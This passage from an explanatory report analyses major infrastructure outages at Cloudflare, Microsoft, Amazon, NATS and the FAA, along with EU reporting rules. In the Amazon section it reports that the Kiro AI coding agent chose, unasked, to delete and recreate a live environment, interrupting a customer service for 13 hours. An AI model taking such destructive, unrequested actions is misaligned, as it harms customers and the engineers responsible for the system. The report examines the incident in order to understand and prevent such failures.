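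Some customers managed to route around Cloudflare. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by Cisco's network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, dates the first of these switches to about 11:48, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem. After X switched at about 13:40, the delay in reaching it rose from 4.1 to 8.3 milliseconds in Seattle, but much more for distant users, from 2.4 to 114 in Dublin and from 1.2 to 112 in Tokyo. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, pointed out that websites that bypassed Cloudflare also lost its protection against malicious traffic.

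### What the model had to do with it

The outage came from a database query and a proxy that could not handle a long list, not from a bad decision by an AI. A filter made entirely of handwritten rules would have failed the same way if it had loaded its rules from that file.

Machine learning still helps explain why the failure was worldwide. A model that has to keep up with attackers needs fresh inputs, and Cloudflare had built a way to deliver them everywhere within minutes. It released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, and could undo a bad release automatically, but configuration files skipped those stages. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan it published a month later, a configuration change reached 90% of its servers within seconds.

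The servers in Lisbon and Tokyo failed together because they had loaded the same file, which makes this a common-mode failure. The failure also cascaded inside the company. A storage service failed because it relied on the proxy, and the login system failed because it relied on the storage service.

The older version of the proxy, which some customers used, did not crash but gave every request a score of zero. Websites that blocked likely bots turned away large numbers of real people, while websites that ignored the score were unaffected. A visitor who was turned away could easily have blamed the model, but the zero only meant that the scoring had failed. This failure is in one respect more worrying than a crash, because it doesn't produce error messages that an alarm can count, and a zero looks like an ordinary score.

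A tally of AI incidents could reasonably include or exclude this outage. In 2026 Cloudflare described the trigger as a failed rollout of its machine-learning classifier. That is accurate if "AI system" covers the model and everything that feeds it, but it could mislead readers into thinking the model had misjudged the traffic.

### Failing open, closed or stale

A filter that cannot load its latest instructions can fail open, as PayPal's filter did, fail closed, or keep using the last instructions that worked, which engineers call failing stale. Cloudflare's newer proxy failed closed, though apparently nobody had decided that it should.

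Failing stale, or continuing to use the last good feature file, would have been by far the best choice in November. A file from 11:20 would have been almost as good at 11:25, and even at 14:30 the model would at worst have missed some of the newest bots. A proxy could also have rejected the bad file with a simple test, such as refusing any list three times as long as the previous one.

Old data can also be dangerous, as FirstEnergy's operators found in 2003 when their charts kept drawing a flat line at the last valid reading. A filter that falls back on an old file should alert staff when it does so, and there should be a limit on how old that file may become.

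Sometimes no good file is available, for example on a server that has just been installed. Whether the filter should then fail open or closed depends on the website. A newspaper would probably prefer a few hours of unwanted bots to an error page. A bank might prefer to close its login page, because criminals use bots to try out stolen passwords. Failing open also gives attackers a reason to break the filter. Cloudflare's policy for Bot Management is now to fail stale and, if that is impossible, to fail open. In December 2025 Cloudflare (2025) said that some services would probably let customers choose. This seems sensible, since customers know best how much an outage or an attack would harm them.

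### Two more outages and a repair programme

Cloudflare had another worldwide outage 17 days later, before it had finished changing how it distributes configuration. In February 2026, a change made as part of the repair programme caused a third outage.

| Date | What set it off | Duration | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Oversized feature file for the bot model | About 3 hours, with some effects for 5½ | Most of Cloudflare's core traffic |
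| 5 December 2025 | Switching off an internal testing tool | 25 minutes | Customers with 28% of its web traffic |
| 20 February 2026 | Automated clean-up that deleted the wrong records | About 5 hours | A quarter of the address blocks that customers had brought to Cloudflare |

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* puts the November outage at about two hours and ten minutes, and the company's review of the February outage gives a total of six hours and seven minutes. Each total is about an hour off the published timeline, so both are probably errors.

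In December, Cloudflare was hurrying to protect customers from a newly discovered security hole in React, a popular tool for building websites. It released one change in stages but sent a second, which turned off a testing tool, through the instant system. The second change triggered a bug that had been in the older proxy for years. No machine-learning model was involved. This time the newer proxy was unaffected, as was Cloudflare's network in China, though the company did not say why the Chinese network was spared.

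The February failure came from an attempt to replace a risky manual task with automation. According to *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026), a program was supposed to request the address blocks awaiting deletion, but it left a value empty, and the system returned all blocks. The program then began deleting them one at a time, which spared most customers. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had deleted about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. At that rate, the rest would have taken another two and a half hours. *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that the company was trying to make changes less risky when a bug in the new automation caused the outage.

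On 1 May 2026 Cloudflare announced that the programme was complete. Most configuration changes now go out in stages, with automatic checks and a quick way to undo them. Staff have backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 of them took part in an emergency drill in April. AI tools review all code against a list of internal rules, one of which forbids the programming shortcut that crashed the proxy in November. These tools help prevent another outage, but if they miss one kind of error, they will miss it throughout the company's code.

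Some services release changes first to non-paying customers, whatever country they are in. A bad update should now affect a small share of users in many countries instead of nearly everyone. This is a clear improvement, but each national authority would see an even smaller part of such a failure.

Cloudflare still has outages, mostly limited ones. Cloudflare's *post mortem* list includes a routing error at its Miami data centre in January 2026. Exactly a year after the November 2025 outage, a network disruption affected seven Indian cities, according to *Cloudflare* (2026), a page on the incident-tracking site outages.live. Eight days later the control panel partly failed, but outages.live recorded no effect on stored content or security at the servers.

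### Which authorities had to be told

The EU had the clearest reporting rule. Its cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires companies to report significant incidents, whether accidents or attacks, with a first warning within 24 hours. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), an incident at a content delivery network is significant if the network is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. Limited availability also counts if it lasts more than an hour for over 5% of the network's EU users or over a million of them, whichever number is smaller.

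The November outage almost certainly met the second test. The December outage met neither because it lasted only 25 minutes, although it affected customers who account for more than a quarter of Cloudflare's traffic. It would have counted only under another test, such as a direct loss to Cloudflare of more than €500,000. The February outage lasted long enough but may not have affected enough users.

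Only one country receives the report. According to DataGuidance, a legal information service, content delivery networks answer to the EU state where they have their main establishment, whereas telecoms operators answer to every member state where they provide services. The first test of main establishment in the directive's text, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, is where the company takes its decisions, which the full rule specifies as decisions about cybersecurity. If a company takes those outside the EU, as an American one may, the next test is where it carries out its security operations, and after that where it has most of its EU staff.

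Cloudflare's home country under NIS2 is plausibly Portugal, though not certainly. In October 2024, it announced an office and technical hub in Lisbon (Cloudflare, 2024), but it also has offices in Paris and Munich. Portugal missed that month's deadline for putting NIS2 into national law. *Transposition of the NIS 2 Directive*, a guide to the Portuguese proposal by the law firm PLMJ, names the national cybersecurity centre, CNCS, as the supervisor. Other countries were late too, and DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, called implementation inconsistent. Cloudflare's duty to report the November outage may therefore have depended on which country was its home.

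In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission requires telephone companies and similar carriers to report outages, but its rules did not cover content delivery networks. Most other governments learned of the outage the same way the public did. Cloudflare's review contained much more detail than a regulator usually gets in a first report, but Cloudflare published it voluntarily, and another company might not.

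On the day of the outage, the EU's financial authorities published their first list of critical third-party providers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* counts 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Cloudflare was not on the list. A bank whose website failed might have had to report that to its own supervisor, so the authorities could have received many reports from Cloudflare's customers and none from Cloudflare.

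Cloudflare opposes a draft EU law that would extend some telecoms rules to content delivery networks. It argues that these networks already comply with NIS2 and that more rules would not protect users better. The argument has some force on prevention, because a telecoms regulator would probably not have spotted the faulty query. It is weaker on keeping authorities informed, because under the current rules a failure that affects all 27 countries may be reported directly to only one authority.

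### AI in telecoms networks

Some telecoms operators that use AI for forecasting and fault-finding have begun to let AI agents make repairs too. In early 2025, the German operator Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud presented RAN Guardian, an agent that monitors the operator's mobile network for performance problems and can correct them.

How closely such a tool resembles Cloudflare's depends on how it gets its updates. A traffic forecast that planners read once a week has little in common with it. Filters for scam calls and fraudulent text messages are probably the closest match, since fraudsters also change tactics quickly and the filters need frequent new data. Energy-saving software is in between. It acts without approval, and a bad setting could put thousands of radio cells to sleep at once, but operators have time to try new settings in one city first.

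Most mobile networks are national, which limits how far one operator's mistake can spread, but a supplier's mistake could spread further because a few manufacturers equip networks on every continent. Operators usually test a supplier's software before installing it, but a supplier that retrains and updates a model remotely could bypass that step.

Telecoms networks can fail in a similar way without AI. In November 2023 Optus, an Australian operator, lost service nationwide after a change in the routing information it received from an international network. As at Cloudflare, the incoming data exceeded a fixed limit, in this case a safety setting that made Optus's routers disconnect themselves, cutting off about 10 million customers. An AI tool that takes its data from another country's network would need the same protection as the bot model, starting with a check on incoming data and a recent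 good copy to fall back on.

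## Cloud outages that crossed borders: Microsoft in November 2026 and Amazon in October 2025

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft had an outage that lasted nearly 24 hours and cut off email for millions of people around the world. Cloudflare's worst outage, a year earlier, had lasted about three hours. In October 2025, a fault in Virginia took down Amazon's cloud business, which rents out computing power and storage over the internet, for about 14 hours and disrupted British banking apps. Neither company blamed AI. In both the Microsoft and Amazon outages, systems meant to route around faults made the disruption worse, and companies are now starting to give AI agents that kind of work.

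### The July defect

Microsoft 365 is a package of office services that includes Teams, for chat and calls, and Outlook email, which runs on a system called Exchange Online. Users reach these services through gateway servers, which pass each connection to the right service.

In July 2026 Microsoft updated these gateways to fix an earlier problem, and the update contained a defect. Under heavy load, many processes inside Windows waited for the same locked resource, which engineers call lock contention, until the server ran out of processor time and memory. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that Microsoft had run its load tests on machines with fewer processor cores, where contention is less severe. Microsoft released the update gradually over several weeks, and it then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. A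 staged release, which Cloudflare adopted for its configuration files, mostly catches faults that appear soon after a change, but this one appeared only under conditions that had not yet occurred.

Microsoft's preliminary review described those conditions, according to *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. Teams can use two independent gateway systems. About 15 hours before the outage, a problem made Teams switch to the one that also carries Exchange Online, and a few servers began to fail. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was already out of service. When American offices reached their busiest hours, the remaining servers hit the July defect and stopped responding. Traffic management systems sent their users to healthy servers, which then failed too.

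| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 November, about 01:20 | Teams moves to the shared gateway |
| 16:20 | Engineers receive an urgent alert, and the official outage begins |
| Within two hours | More than 80% of the gateway's servers are unresponsive at the worst point |
| 19:20 | Engineers establish that servers are missing, not that traffic has grown |
| 22:00 | Restarts and attempts to bypass the fault have not worked |
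| 13 November, 07:30 | Microsoft reports "positive results" from its repairs |
| About 10:30 | Service starts to return in Asia, then in North America and Europe |
| 16:10 | The official outage ends |

Microsoft divides its servers into regional groups so that a failure in one should not spread to another. The company said that "a separate issue" prevented this division from stopping the cascade. As a result, an overload at peak American hours took down services in Tokyo at about one in the morning, and they stayed down throughout Friday's working day in Japan.

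Microsoft's explanation of the missing capacity changed. On 13 November it blamed a problem during an earlier network upgrade. Two days later, the preliminary review attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before the outage. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final review of 20 November, attributed it to planned maintenance. All three explanations could describe the same event if maintenance for an upgrade went wrong. But if Microsoft took the servers out on purpose, it could perhaps have put them back when Teams moved, 15 hours before the collapse. The final review describes the combination of conditions as within normal limits, so staff may have seen no reason to do so.

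The outage lasted longer for some customers than others. Redmond (2026), a Microsoft 365 specialist, writes in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* that his own email was back after nearly 18 hours. WinFuture's *Microsoft-Ausfall* (2026) gives about 12 hours, which must be too short for many users. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the final review, the official figure of 23 hours and 50 minutes counts the time until the impact ended, but Microsoft declared the incident resolved only at 04:15 UTC on 14 November, after clearing the email backlog.

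### Failover and reconnection

Failover moves work from a failed component to a working one. It protects well against a fault in a single server when the others have spare capacity. If servers are failing because they are overloaded, failover adds to the load on the remaining ones, making them more likely to fail too.

This can happen suddenly. In a hypothetical example, 100 servers share 6,000 units of traffic, and a hidden defect makes any server freeze at 80 units.

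| Step | Traffic | Working servers | Load on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 6,000 | 100 | 60 |
| 14 servers out of service | 6,000 | 86 | 70 |
| Another service moves in (10% more traffic) | 6,600 | 86 | 77 |
| Afternoon peak (5% more) | 6,930 | 86 | 81 |
| First server freezes | 6,930 | 85 | 82 |

The first three steps do no visible harm. After the fourth, nothing stops the collapse, because each frozen server raises the load on the rest. Without the defect, a server that could carry 150 units would easily have handled the same afternoon's load. This fits Microsoft's claim that the three conditions were harmless by themselves.

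Restarting the servers one by one does not work either. If engineers bring back 10 of the 100, each receives 693 units of waiting traffic and freezes again at once. At least 87 would have to return together. Engineers can instead turn most users away at first. Ten servers can safely serve just under 800 units, or about 11% of the demand, and engineers can admit more users as more servers return. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, confirmed that returning servers had failed in this way, according to ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026). Microsoft eventually restored service gradually, checking at each stage that it was stable.

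Users' devices add to the load. A phone that can't reach its mailbox tries again, and ten million phones trying every ten seconds make a million attempts per second. If each waits ten minutes on average, that falls to about 17,000. Well-designed programs therefore wait longer after each failed attempt and add a random delay so that they don't all retry in the same second.

Power grids rely on load shedding to stop this kind of collapse. The equivalent in a data centre is a rule that refuses a share of requests when servers approach their limit. The rule inconveniences the customers it refuses, but they would be a small minority if it acted early enough.

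Microsoft also could not quickly undo the faulty change with its normal tools, because the defect was months old. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behaviour. Microsoft plans to limit Teams' failover to single regions by the end of 2026, and to give different services separate gateway capacity by the end of March 2027. The second change should matter more, because it would prevent a surge in Teams traffic from stopping email.

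### Effects in 74 countries

Downdetector, a website where users report faults, received reports from 74 countries and territories within about an hour, according to InternetUA's *Збій Microsoft порушив роботу компаній і державних установ у світі* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of CNN's coverage. The number of reports eventually passed 7.4 million, according to The Korea Times' *Microsoft restores service to Outlook and Teams after global outage* (2026).

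| Place | Reported disruption |
|---|---|
| Japan | Government systems, with some offices going back to paper |
| Philippines | Courts |
| Australia | Schools, courts and government agencies |
| Hong Kong | Work at Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs |
| India | Email support at the airlines IndiGo and Akasa Air |
| South Africa | Systems at the airline CemAir |
| Portugal | Government, health services and schools |
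| United Kingdom | A warning that pharmacies might process prescriptions more slowly |
| United States | City governments, police departments and court hearings |

Most of these entries come from InternetUA. The Portuguese one is from Euronews' *Microsoft 365 global outage disrupts Portuguese government, health services and schools* (2026), and the British one is from Deutscher's *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide* (2026). Deutscher also reports that the shipping company Maersk and the stock exchange operator Euronext warned customers of communication problems.

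The outage halted at least one bond repurchase in Europe, in which a borrower buys back its own debt, and some organisations returned to fax machines, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Hours-Long Microsoft Outage Disrupts Businesses, Governments Globally* (2026). The parties to the repurchase presumably relied on email to exchange offers or confirmations. CNA's *Faxes, phones and Bluetooth* (2026) found that most companies' core systems kept running and Air India's flights were unaffected. Critical infrastructure mostly kept working, but the people who run it had trouble reaching each other. That is less harmful than a blackout, but it would be serious during one, when control rooms and ministries have to coordinate quickly. The expert panel on the Iberian blackout asked for voice links that don't depend on public networks, and the same argument applies to email.

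Some of the damage was hard to notice. Microsoft's security software removes emails from mailboxes after delivery if it later recognises them as harmful. During the outage it did so late because it could not get current information on threats. Another tool checks web links when users click on them. While the check was unavailable, users could skip it if their employer's settings allowed it. Employers probably chose those settings without an outage like this in mind.

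A separate failure in American air traffic control on 13 November added to the confusion, but officials had no evidence of a link, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026).

People quickly suspected AI, but Microsoft said the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", in a statement reproduced in Tsai (2026), *Microsoft Outage*. The causes given in Microsoft's reviews fit that denial, since lock contention is a common fault in ordinary software and the failover was automatic. The denial is broad enough to rule out AI's involvement in writing the July update too, but outsiders can't check that without the update's history. The outage also disrupted Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

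Microsoft published the full preliminary review only in a portal for its customers' administrators and posted a shorter version on social media. A ministry that used Microsoft 365 could read the full text, while an authority in the same country that used another email system had to rely on journalists, leaked copies or whatever it could obtain through its legal powers. Microsoft is on the EU's list of critical third-party providers for finance, so financial supervisors there have a better way to get such information than the authorities responsible for hospitals or courts.

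### Amazon, 20 October 2025

Amazon's outage began when the domain name system (DNS) entry for DynamoDB, a database service, no longer contained any addresses in the company's Virginia region. Programs use DNS to look up a server's numerical address from its name. DynamoDB's servers were still working, but programs could not open new connections to them.

According to Amazon's published review, two automated programs emptied the entry. One, the planner, regularly wrote a plan listing which servers should receive traffic. Three copies of the other, the enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies worked independently so that updates would continue if one failed.

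1. One enactor picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the planner wrote many newer plans, and a second enactor applied one of the latest.
3. The slow enactor reached the main DynamoDB entry and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it made it, but was now out of date.
4. The second enactor, tidying up, deleted plans that were much older than the one it had just applied. One of these was now in use, so the entry lost all its addresses.

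The automation could not repair the empty entry, so staff had to do it by hand. The fault was a race condition, the same kind that stalled FirstEnergy's alarm program in 2003. Each enactor ran as programmed, and testing either one alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

DynamoDB was working again after less than three hours, but much of Amazon's cloud was not. The machines Amazon rents to customers keep a kind of lease with a management system, and many leases had expired while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the management system tried to renew them all. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing and went back into the queue, a state Amazon called "congestive collapse". Engineers had to hold back new work and restart parts of the system, which took until about 12:30 UTC.

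Automatic failover then caused further problems. Automatic checks tested new machines before their network settings had arrived, marked them as failed and took them out of service, then returned them when a later check succeeded. At 16:36 UTC engineers switched off automatic failover, which let healthy machines stay in use. Service returned to normal at about 20:50, some 14 hours after the outage began.

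The damage reached other countries because companies abroad run systems in Virginia, Amazon's oldest region, and because some functions that customers use worldwide, such as changing who may access an account, depended on Virginia even for customers whose own machines were in Europe. In Britain, customers of Lloyds Bank and Bank of Scotland had trouble with their accounts, and the tax authority's website was affected. Ookla, which owns Downdetector, counted over 17 million reports worldwide. That is more than twice the number for Microsoft's longer outage, but Amazon's outage hit games and social apps, whose users are probably quicker to report a fault than office workers.

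A bank could have chosen a British region and still depended on systems in Virginia without knowing it. Phones in some Greenlandic towns similarly relied on equipment in Spain, but the bank's dependency was inside one supplier's product. Only Amazon had a complete list of such links.

### The AI coding tool

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing Amazon employees, reported on a smaller Amazon interruption that did involve an AI agent. In mid-December 2025, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a live system. The agent chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. A service that shows customers their spending was interrupted for 13 hours. The newspaper also reported a second incident involving an AI tool.

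Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error", saying access controls had given the engineer's role broader permissions than intended. It said any developer tool or a manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption, it said, had affected one service in one of its 39 regions, in mainland China, and had prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected its cloud business was entirely false. It also said it had since added safeguards, including requiring a colleague to review access to live systems.

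The two accounts of the December incident are mostly compatible. Amazon didn't deny that the tool was involved, and it is right that the agent could delete only what its permissions allowed. But permissions written for an engineer rely on an engineer's caution. Few people would try to repair a live service by deleting it, and those who considered it would probably ask someone first. "User error" is a fair description of who was responsible, but it doesn't explain why the error turned into an outage. Amazon's new rule requiring a second person suggests that it recognized some of this too.

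The incident stayed in one region and did little harm, so it is weak evidence about large outages. But it is a documented example of an agent taking a destructive step that nobody had specifically asked for.

### When agents make or approve changes

An AI agent that repairs cloud systems could have helped Microsoft. Engineers needed three hours to work out that the problem was missing servers rather than increased traffic, and an agent reading thousands of logs at once might have done it in minutes. It might also have detected the isolated server failures in the 15 hours beforehand, though a simple rule that counted failed servers could have done the same.

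Having several agents make repairs at once is riskier. Amazon's enactors illustrate the problem, since each acted on information that another had already made out of date. AI agents would have more options than the enactors did and would choose among them less consistently, so engineers would find the resulting collisions harder to predict or reproduce. Databases have long solved this problem with locks and version numbers, which make a program check again at the moment it writes. The same checks work for agents, provided that the system enforces them rather than just instructing the agent to be careful.

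Agents can also add to the reconnection load, because an agent whose request fails may try again, try another route, or ask other agents for help. Unless designers limit this, a thousand office agents locked out of their email could produce far more traffic than a thousand people, most of whom would stop trying and wait.

A second person's approval is useful because that person may notice what the first one missed. If the same model writes and approves a change, it may miss the same errors both times, as in a common-mode failure. Suppose a model makes 100 serious errors. An independent reviewer that misses one in ten would let ten through, while one that shares the model's assumptions might let through 50. Using a different supplier's model as the reviewer should help, though models trained on similar data may still miss some of the same errors. For the July defect, the easiest safeguard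 was a load test on the machines Microsoft actually used.

Loss of expertise may matter as much. Tsai quotes Goodwins, who told Al Jazeera that many of the people who built Microsoft's systems had left and taken their knowledge with them. That is one outsider's opinion, and the published causes don't confirm it. But if agents take over routine repairs, fewer engineers will practise them, and the remaining staff will mostly handle the unusual failures that the agents could not solve.

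### Would a European provider be safer?

The Microsoft outage coincided with a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin about AI, and it revived the argument for technological sovereignty, meaning less reliance on foreign suppliers. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, told reporters there that only 20% of European digital services run on European infrastructure, according to *Microsoft outage revives Europe's sovereignty push* (Stan, 2026). Mensch did not mention the outage, and his company would gain from European spending. But the Finnish MEP Aura Salla linked the outage to sovereignty and said that government contracts should support European technology. Johannes Schätzl, a German Social Democrat, said sovereignty "must be measured by whether we can remain operational" during such an outage.

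Schätzl's test is a good one, but a provider's nationality does not determine whether an organisation passes it. Deutscher notes that organisations running Exchange Server, Microsoft's email software for customers' own machines, were not affected. Although the product is American, they kept their email because it did not depend on the shared gateways. Running such servers has its own risks, and attackers broke into tens of thousands of them in 2021. A ministry with American email and a tested European backup would pass Schätzl's test, whereas one with only European email would fail it when its provider went down.

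Domestic providers also have outages. In March 2021 a fire destroyed a Strasbourg data centre owned by the French company OVHcloud, and some customers permanently lost data. In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre took 647 public systems offline and destroyed civil servants' files that had no backup. National authorities had full jurisdiction over both providers, as they did over Optus when its network failed across Australia.

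Another difficulty is that European alternatives remain a fraction of the size of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Euronews' *Can Europe's tech firms really replace Amazon, Google and Microsoft?* (2026). Smaller providers have fewer regions to switch to when one fails, though their outages also reach fewer people. If public bodies all moved to the same European company, they would again depend on a single provider, though on a smaller scale. Many European data centres also run American software, so a faulty update like the one from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 would affect them too.

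The best argument for a domestic provider is that a national authority could oversee it before, during and after a failure. The authority could demand the full review, inspect the load tests, ask for a list of hidden links between regions, and order the provider to separate email from video calls before the next outage, rather than learn of the plan from the press. It could also make the company report quickly during an outage. A foreign government also could not order a domestic provider to cut off service, though that risk differs from the ones in these outages. The EU's draft cloud law would rank providers by how sovereign they are, and buyers would need separate evidence of how well each one copes with failures.

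A European provider would still be foreign to most European countries. If a Portuguese hospital replaced Microsoft with a French provider, Portugal's authorities would probably depend on French ones for information, as Germany's BaFin depended on Luxembourg's authorities for information about PayPal. Common EU law would make that easier than dealing with a company in Washington State. But Portugal would have full powers only over a Portuguese supplier, and a small country may not have one that can do the job.

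## Air traffic and freight: the UK failure of August 2023 and later cases

Britain's authorities had full powers over the company whose failure disrupted flights across Europe on 28 August 2023. NATS (En Route), known as NERL, runs air traffic control for aircraft crossing UK airspace under a British licence. That morning, a single valid flight plan for a journey from Los Angeles to Paris shut down NERL's flight-plan system and its backup within about 20 seconds. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by four outside experts, traces the failure to ordinary automation, with no AI involved.

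### Devil's Lake and Deauville

Before Eurocontrol passes a flight plan on to the countries that need it, it converts the plan to a European format and adds extra waypoints (named points along the route). NERL's software then works out which part of the route lies in UK airspace. It looks for the points where the aircraft enters and leaves, and it accepts an exit point only if the airline's original plan also lists that name. On 28 August it went through these steps:

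1. It found the entry point, APSOV.
2. It tried SITET and then ETRAT as the exit point. Neither name was in the airline's original plan, so it correctly rejected both.
3. It tried DVL, which Eurocontrol had added to mark Deauville in Normandy. The original plan also contained a DVL, so the software accepted it.
4. The DVL in the original plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The aircraft now appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it, so the software treated the data as corrupt and disconnected itself to keep the error off controllers' screens.

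More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a name with another. NERL had specified that the manufacturer, the German company Frequentis Comsoft, should allow for this, but the programmers left out the necessary logic and neither company's tests caught the omission. Both companies argued that reasonable testing could not have found such an unusual case, since the system had handled over 15 million flight plans without encountering it. But the system had been in service only since 2018, so it failed once in about five years. The panel expected better testing, and it has the stronger case because NERL had put the requirement in writing.

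Restarting the system did not help, because a separate program held incoming plans in a queue and removed each one only after the flight-plan system had finished with it. The Los Angeles plan stayed at the front of the queue and shut the system down again every time engineers reconnected the two programs. It was a public holiday, and the specialist on call took an hour and a half to reach the site. NERL called the manufacturer more than four hours after the failure, and the manufacturer's engineers identified the solution in about 30 minutes.

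Staff typed in flight plans by hand for about six hours. They could handle roughly 60 an hour, against about 800 for the automatic system on a busy day. Controllers' computers already held four hours of flight data, but that data goes out of date as aircraft change speed or route, so staff concentrated on updating flights already in the air. NERL and Eurocontrol restricted departures to keep traffic manageable:

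| UK local time | Flights allowed per hour in UK airspace |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | 360 |
| 12:20 | 60 |
| 13:00 | 30 |
| 15:24 | NERL starts to ease the limits |
| 18:03 | No limits |

The failure affected over 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 waited more than three hours and another 300,000 had shorter delays, according to ITIJ's *New CAA interim report investigates air traffic control failure*. Some did not finish their journeys until the following weekend. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result, a success for the staff and for a design that stops the system when safety is uncertain.

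The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, of which airlines bore about £65 million. NERL estimated that having specialist engineers on site at all times would cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. A failure like this every five years would cost a similar amount, £15 million to £20 million a year on average. But engineers would shorten a failure without preventing it, and passengers and airlines bear most of the cost of a long one. The panel suggested extra cover in the busy summer months, which seems a sensible compromise.

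The CAA, which also oversees NERL's safety, had not audited the changes to this system. It chose what to audit mainly by importance for safety, and it judged correctly that a failure would be safe. It did not normally consider how many flights a failure would ground. The panel asked it to consider this in future and to check whether it had enough inspectors, because only two engineering inspectors had been dedicated to this work since 2018.

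### Why the backup failed too

The main and backup systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, so the backup would have taken over if a disk had failed or a room had flooded. But both ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so the same input led to the same result. The panel described this as a risk of common-mode failure. The switch to the backup made that failure certain because it passed on the flight plan that had stopped the main system.

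A third or fourth machine running the same program would have stopped at the same plan.

Two different programs would probably not have contained the same mistake. NERL uses different software in its radio and radar systems, but it said that doing the same for flight plans would cost too much, and neither NERL nor the manufacturer knew of any other air traffic service that did this. A cheaper solution would be to set the faulty plan aside and carry on processing the others. NERL objected that the software could not distinguish one faulty plan from thousands. The manufacturer added that messages must stay in order, because a later message may amend an earlier one.

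The panel still thought the system should have isolated the plan. A limit on the number of isolated plans would address much of NERL's objection. The software could set aside up to three plans in ten minutes for staff to examine, and shut down only if a fourth followed. The manufacturer accepted, with hindsight, that the backup should not have received a plan that had already stopped the main system.

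An AI system would need a backup of a different design for the same reason, though its failures might be harder to notice. A trained model given a flight plan with two places called DVL would probably keep running, and it might pick the wrong one and send controllers a plausible route through the wrong airspace. AI could have been more useful before the failure, generating thousands of unusual but valid flight plans for testing. A conventional program that generates random test cases could also do this if someone set it to repeat names.

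### The airport check-in attack, September 2025

Late on 19 September 2025, an attack disabled MUSE, software from the American company Collins Aerospace that lets several airlines share check-in desks and kiosks. Computer Weekly reported that Heathrow, Berlin, Brussels and Dublin had to switch to manual procedures. According to DW's *Airport cyberattacks* (2025), the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, confirmed that the attack used ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays.

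The airports were disrupted together because they used the same product, not because the failure spread from one to another. The effects depended on what backups each had. Brussels cancelled 60 of Monday's flights and asked for a 50% cut in capacity, according to Verdict, while Bloomberg's *Europe Air Travel Snarls Continue After Cyberattack* (2025) quoted Heathrow's statement that most flights were operating. British Airways had its own backup system and kept working, according to the Wikipedia article *Collins Aerospace cyberattack*.

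Britain's cyber security centre worked with Collins and the transport ministry, and ENISA said that it could not yet share further details, teiss reported. A problem at one supplier therefore affected four countries. The public accounts do not mention AI. As in the UK failure, the fallback was people working by hand, with far less capacity.

### The American ground stop, November 2026

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November 2026, a few hours after Microsoft's email outage ended, the network linking American air traffic facilities became unstable, affecting 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide, and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* describes the stop as a precaution. Parts of the radio and radar systems still worked, and about 3,500 aircraft landed, according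 to EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026).

Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though the FAA said the ground stop did not cause all of them. Delayed and rescheduled flights took about three days to clear, according to Vasile (2026) in *L3Harris*.

A flood of roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had overwhelmed old equipment. The network recovered after the contractor, L3Harris, blocked two sites, one in Texas and one in Arkansas, where it had been installing a new router. The parties disagree about the cause:

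- L3Harris blames two incompatible types of router and says that a recent switch from copper wire to fibre made the problem worse, according to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*.
- The router's manufacturer, which Hanson also quotes, says that the device worked as the installer had configured it.
- Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, told senators on 2 December that L3Harris had configured the router wrongly, which created a loop of data, and had not monitored the network adequately, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026).

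ABC News reported that Duffy admitted the FAA's oversight had also fallen short, and that his department asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris. The manufacturer and L3Harris both have a commercial interest in their versions of events, and the department has an interest in blaming a contractor. None of the three accounts involves AI. An alarm on the number of connection attempts, with or without a trained model, would have detected the flood, but somebody would still have had to trace it to Arkansas.

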